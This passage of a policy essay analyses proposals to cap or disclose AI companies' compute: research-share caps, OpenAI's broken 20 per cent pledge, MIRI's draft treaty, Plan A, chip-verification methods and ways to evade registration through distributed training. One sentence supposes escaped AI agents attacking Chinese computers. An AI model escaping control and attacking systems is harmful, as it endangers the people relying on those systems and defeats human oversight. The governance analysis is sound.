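If only American companies accepted a cap, they could lose part of their lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. This advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese companies recover half of that lead through distillation.

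A cap would reduce the American lead proportionally less than the computing advantage, because each step in capability takes several times more computing than the one before. If 16 times the computing is worth a lead of 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. Cutting American research from 64 to 19 per cent of computing would reduce the advantage from 16 times to just under five times, leaving a lead of about seven months before accounting for distillation. This assumes that Chinese companies do not change how they divide their own chips.

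ChinaTalk concludes that under such limits the United States would lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it. Chinese companies would also be learning from less advanced American models. But the cap would have to last, and the remaining lead would be small if Chinese companies found another large source of chips.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) would wait before slowing anything down. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what level. A company would face pressure to move computing and staff to new applications of existing AI, or to work that makes automation safer, only if it passed that level. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in a related guest post, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, that they are not certain the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harms, especially if governments regulate badly. They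 still want more disclosure about automated research now, because their own plan would be impossible without preparation.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, objects to treating all use of AI to improve AI as dangerous. It supports forbidding companies to hand control of AI development to AI systems, but warns that broader restrictions would sacrifice economic growth and national security. A percentage cap is open to this criticism because it treats closely supervised experiments the same as those that agents run by themselves, though it has the advantage that nobody has to decide which of the two is safe.

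Both sides could therefore support the disclosures while disagreeing about the cap. Waiting for proof of danger before imposing a cap avoids needless restrictions, but the cap could come too late if research accelerates as quickly as Larsen and Dean fear.

### The four options of August 2026

The AI Futures Project had already proposed limits on how companies divide their computing. After more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues took about a week to draw up the four options in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026).

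The simplest option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues regard the ban as a stopgap until there are rules that allow training to resume.

They would then set two minimum shares, for example 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the shares. The government would measure the models' capabilities, perhaps with Epoch AI's index, and adjust the minimums if progress was too fast or too slow.

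As an alternative to minimum shares, companies could wait some time, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. This is much longer than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants.

The last option is a limit on risk, enforced by independent assessors. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best in principle, since it would let a company advance quickly if it could show that its methods were safe. They offer the example of a limit of 1 per cent existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) per company per month. Such a limit sounds strict, but a company that just met it for a year would run a total risk of:

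1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

Nobody can measure such a risk to within a percentage point, and the authors acknowledge that a malicious or incompetent government could more easily abuse a subjective assessment. A share of chip-hours is a cruder measure of danger, but an auditor can check it against records.

### Research that serves both safety and capability

Much safety research, such as work on better methods for finding errors in a model's reasoning, also makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean count work as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if its main purpose is safety. They admit that many cases are hard to classify and say the exact definition matters less than making sure large capability gains aren't missed.

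The proposal's strict rule closes an obvious loophole but discourages some valuable work. If a company with 190,000 chips for capabilities research wants to use 20,000 on the error-finding method, it has to take them from projects that might bring in more money. A looser rule would let the company classify the method, and perhaps much of its other work, as uncapped.

Monitoring raises a similar problem, and it adds noticeably to the cost of a training run. Larsen and Dean would log each monitoring job with a link to the work it checks, but their safeguards category covers monitors that look for misuse. If monitoring a training run counted as part of the run, a company could fit more research under the cap by monitoring its models less closely. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns against this kind of effect in rules that count computing. Exempting all monitoring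 from the cap would be safer, provided auditors checked that nobody trained on the results.

The August proposal avoids the need to separate safety research from capabilities research. Companies would have to publish all the code and results from their safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that disguised valuable capabilities research as safety work would therefore give it to its competitors. This is a strong deterrent, but the publication requirement works badly for research that is dangerous to publish, such as methods for getting past safeguards. The exceptions could also grow until they covered the work that companies most wanted to hide.

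### Computing outside the company's records

A company can also have another firm do the research. It could rent chips through a subsidiary, pay a supplier to generate training data, or ask a partner to run experiments and send back the results. If the supplier used 50,000 chips, the company's own log could be accurate and still omit them, even though they equal more than a quarter of the 190,000 chips it declared for capabilities research.

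Larsen and Dean consider outside computing one of the most worrying ways to evade their system, partly because it can happen without anyone lying. They would have companies state explicitly that they are not doing it. An auditor could compare that statement with cloud bills, contracts and payments to data suppliers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would also count the work that goes into a model before its developer receives it. But many suppliers sell the same data or training tasks to several laboratories, so an auditor would need a rule for dividing the computing behind them among those laboratories.

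An older forum proposal, *Publicly disclosing compute expenditure daily as a safety regulation*, would require disclosures to include chips that a company rents through intermediaries. It predicts that companies will disguise AI spending as spending on other products, and proposes severe financial and criminal penalties to deter executives.

Hidden jobs are easier to find on a company's own chips. At 1.5 kW each, 50,000 busy chips draw 75 MW, so if the log listed them as idle, the data centre's electricity meter would show more power use than the log implied. The meter could not reveal a mislabelled job, because a chip draws much the same power whether it is training a more capable model or a safer one.

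### Trade secrets and competition law

Competitors could learn something from the published shares. If a company's research share jumped from 15 to 30 per cent in a fortnight, they could guess that it had begun a large training run. Publishing averages over several months would reveal less, but would also let a company exceed the cap for a while without outsiders noticing.

The auditor would see far more, including code, datasets and customers' conversations. A spy who got into the auditor's systems might learn how several leading companies train their models. Keeping the records on each company's own premises would reduce this danger, but the auditor would then depend on equipment the company controls. Companies may also resist publishing the evidence behind an auditor's findings, as Anthropic did with METR's report.

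Customers' privacy also limits what an auditor can check. If a contract forbids the company to keep a customer's text, the auditor cannot read it to find out what the model was doing. Staff could exploit this by running their own research through an account that looked like a customer's. To detect this, the auditor would have to rely on payment records, account ownership and the pattern of use.

A cap could also break competition law if the companies agreed on it among themselves. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that such a deal could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. The firm recommends involving the government and says new legislation could be important. A company that published its own figures and set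 its own cap would face less of this risk, but it would have no assurance that others would follow.

### Reasons to misreport and the 6 per cent error

A cap gives companies a reason to falsify their figures. Larsen and Dean say their basic method would not be reliable enough under that pressure. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 per cent even if a company tried hard to cheat.

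This claim is about a system the companies have yet to build, and much depends on what the percentage refers to. If the error were 6 per cent of the declared research share, a company that reported 15 per cent might really be at 16. If it were 6 per cent of the whole fleet, the true share could be 21 per cent. On a million chips, the undeclared part would then be 60,000, enough to complete the example run of 10^26 FLOP in seven weeks. With an error that size, an auditor could still distinguish 19 per cent from 64, but could not check a cap of 5 per cent.

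Larsen and Dean expect three kinds of trouble: executives who lie, staff who deceive their own leaders, and "Goodharting", in which people meet a target on paper while defeating its purpose. They would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California requires. California's fines are too small to deter a large developer, and they want to move the disclosures into financial reports or place them under a stricter law as soon as possible. Chief executives and boards would then have a personal interest in checking the numbers before signing them.

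Companies also have a reason to report honestly. A company that has slowed down may want to prove it so that its competitors feel safe doing the same. Larsen and Dean hope this could start a "race to the top". That seems more likely for the disclosures than for the cap, because a company can publish its figures without giving up any chips.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent and the call for 25

Companies have promised computing for safety work before. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and pledged to give the team, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing the company had secured by then. The team broke up in May 2024, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the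 team had never received close to 20 per cent.

OpenAI later replied that it was still keeping the commitment and had always meant the 20 per cent for "safety efforts happening across our company, not just to a specific team". Critics answered that the announcement had clearly presented the computing as support for the new team. Without a published log and a definition of safety work, outsiders could not establish how much computing OpenAI had used for safety.

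The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Suppose that the company reserved that amount for all four years while its fleet grew 2.5 times a year. The fleet's total computing over the period would equal about 41.5 years' use of the 2023 fleet, and the safety share would be:

(0.2 × 4) ÷ 41.5 ≈ 2%

OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise to the letter while spending 98 per cent of its computing on other things.

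A pledge that refers to current computing avoids this problem. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), posted on LessWrong on 19 November, calls on companies to commit a quarter of their computing to safety by the time their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The share would rise further as models became more capable.

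The 25 per cent comes from nuclear power, where safety often makes up at least 20 to 30 per cent of a plant's capital cost. ptd chooses the score by comparing the $700 billion in damage from the Chernobyl disaster with the $3 billion to $6 billion from a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. Chernobyl was 117 to 233 times as costly, or about seven or eight doublings. If danger doubles with every 5 points on the index, AI would reach that level at a score of about 203 to 208.

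The doubling rule is the weak part of this calculation. Five points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete, and ptd simply assumes that danger doubles too. The commitment might also come very late, since the AI Futures Project's model puts AI that outperforms the best human experts at about 210 points. Even ptd calls 25 per cent at that stage obviously insufficient, but defends it as a demand that companies might accept and that could lead to stricter ones.

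A safety share also slows capabilities research much less than a cap does. Suppose the company in Larsen and Dean's first example raised the share of its million chips used for safeguards and safety research from 8 to 25 per cent, and took all the extra chips from capabilities research. It would still have 470,000 chips for capabilities research. With its fleet growing 2.5-fold a year, that number would return to its old level in about four months.

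## Proposed international caps on training compute

A cap that binds only American companies would shrink their lead over China, so some researchers want governments to agree to limit training by treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set out an early draft, which would have banned developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, has since written a detailed draft treaty.

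In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe developers are not on track to make such a system safe, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a halt.

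### Caps on training and limits on clusters

The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval, approved methods only, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

The main cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American ones. A training run at the cap would cost about $2 million in chip time at the prices in the earlier example. DeepSeek used about three times as much compute as the cap allows to train V3, and xAI used about 500 times as much to train Grok 4. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous and better methods will make models of a given size more capable.

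People could keep using existing models, including the largest. The parameters of many of these models are already public, so governments could not recall them. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop developers from turning an old model into a much stronger one.

The definition of a training run would cause disputes. The British university team in the earlier example wanted to train 40 small models with 5.4×10^21 FLOP each, which is below the approval threshold. But the draft counts a large-scale search that adjusts a model's parameters as one run. If an inspector treated the 40 models as a single search, the total would be 2.2×10^23 FLOP, and the team would need approval.

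The draft also requires owners to register any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on the chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. It is still much stricter than the American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies, which is about 47 times as high.

Within 120 days, each country would have to find all such clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site, but they would still own the chips and use them remotely.

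Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because a cluster of that size would take about two years to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation. At the slower rate in the earlier example, it would take five years, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the cap in seven hours. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor large sites continuously.

### Inspectors, researchers and violators

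The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body under the Council would run the system day to day. Before a training run using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to show this body its code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector on site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could also pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities.

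Declared sites would be under permanent monitoring. The draft by Scher and colleagues also provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by relying on each country's intelligence services and offering whistleblowers protection and asylum.

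If training efficiency triples each year, as mentioned earlier, a training run that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under the cap in about four years. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose models, on training across separate sites, and on more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

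To enforce this, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in former AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But roughly 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and any of them could come up with an idea that needs few chips.

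A country that suspects a violation would first ask for an explanation, which the other country would have to give within five days. The Council could then demand closer monitoring, require the suspected country to give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage AI development with cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy them by military force, even in a country that never joined. The member would not need the Council's prior approval, but it would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was over.

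The Council would review such an attack afterwards, but under the consensus rule the United States or China could again block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and lets the agreement limit the use of force. This is reasonable if everyone can tell what counts as a violation, but otherwise a mistaken belief about what a data centre was running could start a war.

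### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, whose members also proposed disclosing companies' computing, published a different plan in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents "Plan A", a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the aim as slowing the technology until the world is ready for it.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
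|---|---|---|
| Duration | Until superintelligence is safe, perhaps decades | About ten years |
| Capabilities | Halt general progress | Let them rise gradually under a shared ceiling |
| Algorithms | Restrict the research | Publish most of the research |
| Chips | Register clusters; the Council may limit production | Trace nearly all chips; build more under inspection |

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, explains why the plan allows AI progress to continue. More capable models could do much of the safety research, and researchers would be studying the kind of AI they will eventually have to control. Companies with more chips could also use safer but less efficient methods. For example, they could keep using models that reason in readable text even if models with hidden reasoning needed less computing.

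More chips would make a race more dangerous if the deal collapsed. Plan A would therefore put new American data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and new Chinese ones in Canada. Neither country could easily defend its sites, so each would destroy its own chips before the other could capture them. The plan would require both governments to put valuable equipment within a rival's reach, and Mongolia and Canada to agree.

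### Checking compliance

Inspectors would begin with an inventory of chips. They could compare what owners declare with the sales records of chipmakers and server companies, then visit sites to count the chips. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a supporter, gives the plan's estimate that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Going by Epoch AI's estimates, the remaining 1.5 per cent would still have been about 170,000 to 255,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

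Small clusters are the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues expect countries to register sites with 10,000 chips or more on the first day, those with 1,000 by day 10 and those with 100 by day 100. They expect clusters of 16 to take until the second year, well past the 120-day deadline they propose.

Electricity use also makes large sites easier to detect than small ones. At 1.5 kW per chip, a site with 10,000 H100s draws 15 MW and needs cooling equipment and power lines that are visible in satellite images. Sixteen H100s draw 24 kW, about as much as 19 American homes. Even at a large site, inspectors cannot tell from electricity use what the chips are doing.

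Inspectors could also look for the heavy traffic between chips that training normally involves. They could limit the speed of the connections between chips, so that a site could run models for customers but not train a large model efficiently. Or they could ask the operator to declare every job, then rerun a sample to see whether the results match. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states that company reports do not replace outside verification.

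Some of these methods are in use, while others have no working prototype. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them on a four-step scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative":

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Chips, hours, power and network use | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | Large, busy sites | Deployable now; near-term for picking out AI |
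| Classifying workloads | Training or other work | Deployable with cooperative operators; near-term against cheats |
| Identity checks on customers | Who is renting the chips | Near-term |
| Meters built into chips | Number of operations performed | Requires research and development |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether a run matches its declaration | Among the least mature |
| Limits built into chips | Would stop unauthorised work | Among the least mature |

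An H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. A stronger design would put a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to supervise everything that enters or leaves it. Nobody knows how much this would slow the chip. The taxonomy cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough.

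A treaty between rivals needs these immature tools most, because governments with a lot to hide would not simply hand over honest records. *Introducing Plan A* gives a more optimistic estimate, that technology for monitoring data centres will be ready in one to two years. Its author has recommended grants to organisations developing this technology, so the estimate may be too optimistic. Until the technology works, inspectors would have to stay on site or confirm that the chips are switched off.

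The taxonomy recommends seals and sensors that reveal tampering, like those nuclear inspectors use, instead of hardware that nobody can break into. This standard is more realistic, but it works only if governments respond to evidence of tampering.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer might try to avoid registration by dividing a training run among many clusters, each small enough to be exempt. Rahman (2026) simulated this in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* for a well-funded developer with two years to train a model. The simulation limits each site to 16 H100-equivalents and an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits a second, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. It also assumes that the authorities are searching for hidden sites.

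| Compute, after losses from distribution | Sites | Hardware cost | Run in one cluster that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3×10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4×10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1×10^25 FLOP |

The last column is lower for big runs because small sites have too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on more data than is efficient. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP multiplies the cost by more than 120 but yields only the gain that about three times the compute would give in a single cluster. Registration therefore does little to stop a company that wants to go slightly over MIRI's cap, but it makes secretly matching the frontier very expensive.

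These results come from a model that extrapolates beyond published experiments. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending Plan A, puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. But Rahman's assumptions about larger runs are mostly pessimistic, and training methods are improving.

Sites this small would not stand out by their heat or electricity use. The authorities would have to rely on network monitoring and visits, and even after finding one site they might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run. MIRI's draft already treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so the arrangement would be illegal but hard to detect. Rahman suggests tracking chips, examining companies' accounts and encouraging whistleblowers. These methods should work better against the largest run, which would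 require buying about 75,000 chips and maintaining more than 4,700 sites.

Rahman also recommends that governments require registration above a limit on computing speed, memory, or both. A memory limit would stop developers from choosing slower chips that can hold a larger model. The 1,280-gigabyte limit in MIRI's draft serves this purpose and would require the sites in the 10^25 example to register. It would not apply to the two sites in the cheapest example, which stay within both limits.

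### Whether governments can afford to wait

Barnett argued in *The Closing Window* (August 2026) that imposing a cap only once the danger is obvious, as many officials would prefer, might be too late. Barnett, who also helped write MIRI's draft, lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder. He considers four reversible, such as companies' political influence and a refusal to admit inspectors. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and advances in distributed training. The other five, including the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, would be almost impossible to reverse.

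Running a model trained above the cap would take far fewer chips than training it, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to monitor the small clusters that could run it as well as the large ones that could train its successor.

Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could greatly speed up the development of a harmful one. MIRI's draft lets people keep running existing models because the models available in August 2025 did not seem able to do this. That assumption is much less plausible now, given METR's findings on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. A cap agreed now would probably need some supervision of inference from the start, and the more mature tools in the taxonomy can barely provide it.

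Barnett also cites estimates of algorithmic progress that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the highest rate, training that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under MIRI's cap in about 13 months. Nobody knows which estimate is right, so nobody can say how long governments have to act. This uncertainty is a good reason for inexpensive preparations, such as tracking chips and developing inspection tools, but a weaker reason for an immediate halt, since there may be more time than Barnett fears.

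### Would a cap hold?

Supporters of compute caps cite arms control as a precedent. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and Scher and colleagues credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states. The number still rose, as India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining the treaty and North Korea left it. With superintelligence, Scher and colleagues think a single failure could be fatal.

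The draft agreement requires a country that leaves to give a year's notice and to give up or disable its large clusters during that year. A government determined to race would have little reason to comply. If it kept 100,000 H100s, it could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in a month.

The Plan A co-author reports an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. At the same rate, the chance would reach 75 per cent after twenty years. These numbers are guesses, but they count against a plan that may need decades. Scher and colleagues reply that a shorter halt might not leave enough time to solve alignment, and that world leaders could still end a long one early.

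### Lost benefits and the advantage of cheating

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI, end America's technological lead and hurt industry and financial markets. They would limit these losses by letting people use existing models and by allowing exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for areas such as medicine and self-driving cars. The agreement would still delay better general-purpose models and any contributions they might make to science.

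How much this matters depends on the chance of disaster without a cap. The Plan A co-author estimates a 20 per cent chance of a "great future" with no slowdown, 50 per cent with harsh, uniform compute caps and 95 per cent with Plan A carried out well. Nobody can test these estimates, and the last one favours the co-author's own plan, but they show why someone can support a cap yet consider a simple one wasteful.

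A small violation of a training cap would achieve little at first. If everyone else can still run models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, a country gains nothing from secretly training one with 10^25 FLOP unless it also has better methods. This partly answers the common objection that a cheater would pull ahead while honest countries stopped training.

A covert state project is a more serious threat. Plan A estimates that a competent Chinese one could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing, and one co-author thinks an American one could divert about as much. At the end of 2025 that would have been 57,000 to 85,000 H100-equivalents, enough to match the training compute of Grok 4 in six to eight months. Under Plan A, a covert project would have to catch up with legal projects that kept advancing, but the same co-author still puts the risk of its overtaking them at about 20 per cent.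 Under MIRI's draft, the legal projects would not advance, so a covert one could eventually overtake them given enough time.

The alternative to trusting a rival is to slow down alone, which Scher and colleagues expect would gain the United States about six months. A treaty with imperfect inspections could gain much more time than that, but it could still fail.

### Who would hold the power

Critics of Plan A have called its chip rules a global surveillance state. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the rules to American regulation of addictive medicines, which requires factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. It estimates that the rules would raise the chip industry's regulatory burden from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile. An H100 costs around $40,000, so people with laptops or phones would not notice the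 rules unless production of consumer devices grew so much that governments had to tax the devices or change their chips.

The post acknowledges a larger drawback, which is that Plan A would stop big companies from training new models with public parameters after 2030. In exchange, companies would have to publish their research, so that any firm with enough chips could build a comparable model. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. The post raises the concern that a government might adopt the ban without the requirement to publish.

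This defence does not cover everything in MIRI's draft. Unlike inspecting a factory, which intrudes on a company, interviewing researchers and tracking their jobs intrudes on individuals. The draft also gives two governments control over the rules for everyone else, because the Council can amend the agreement by itself and other members can only make recommendations.

Scher and colleagues answer that the current race is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is near, but if it is far off, the agreement would create strong powers long before anyone needed them. The draft's main checks on those powers are narrow definitions and American and Chinese vetoes.

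### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Reuters reported that month. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold the next exchange by November.

An incident channel could be useful if, for example, escaped AI agents attacked Chinese computers and Beijing mistook the attack for an American operation. The two governments agreed to talk, but the arrangements they announced do not include training caps, cluster registration or inspections.

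Scher and colleagues describe six stages leading to their agreement and its eventual end. The second stage includes secure channels, yearly confidential disclosures about the most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of large training runs. Negotiations on caps begin only in the third. The two countries also have to settle their dispute over American export controls, because the draft assumes that members can sell AI chips to one another.
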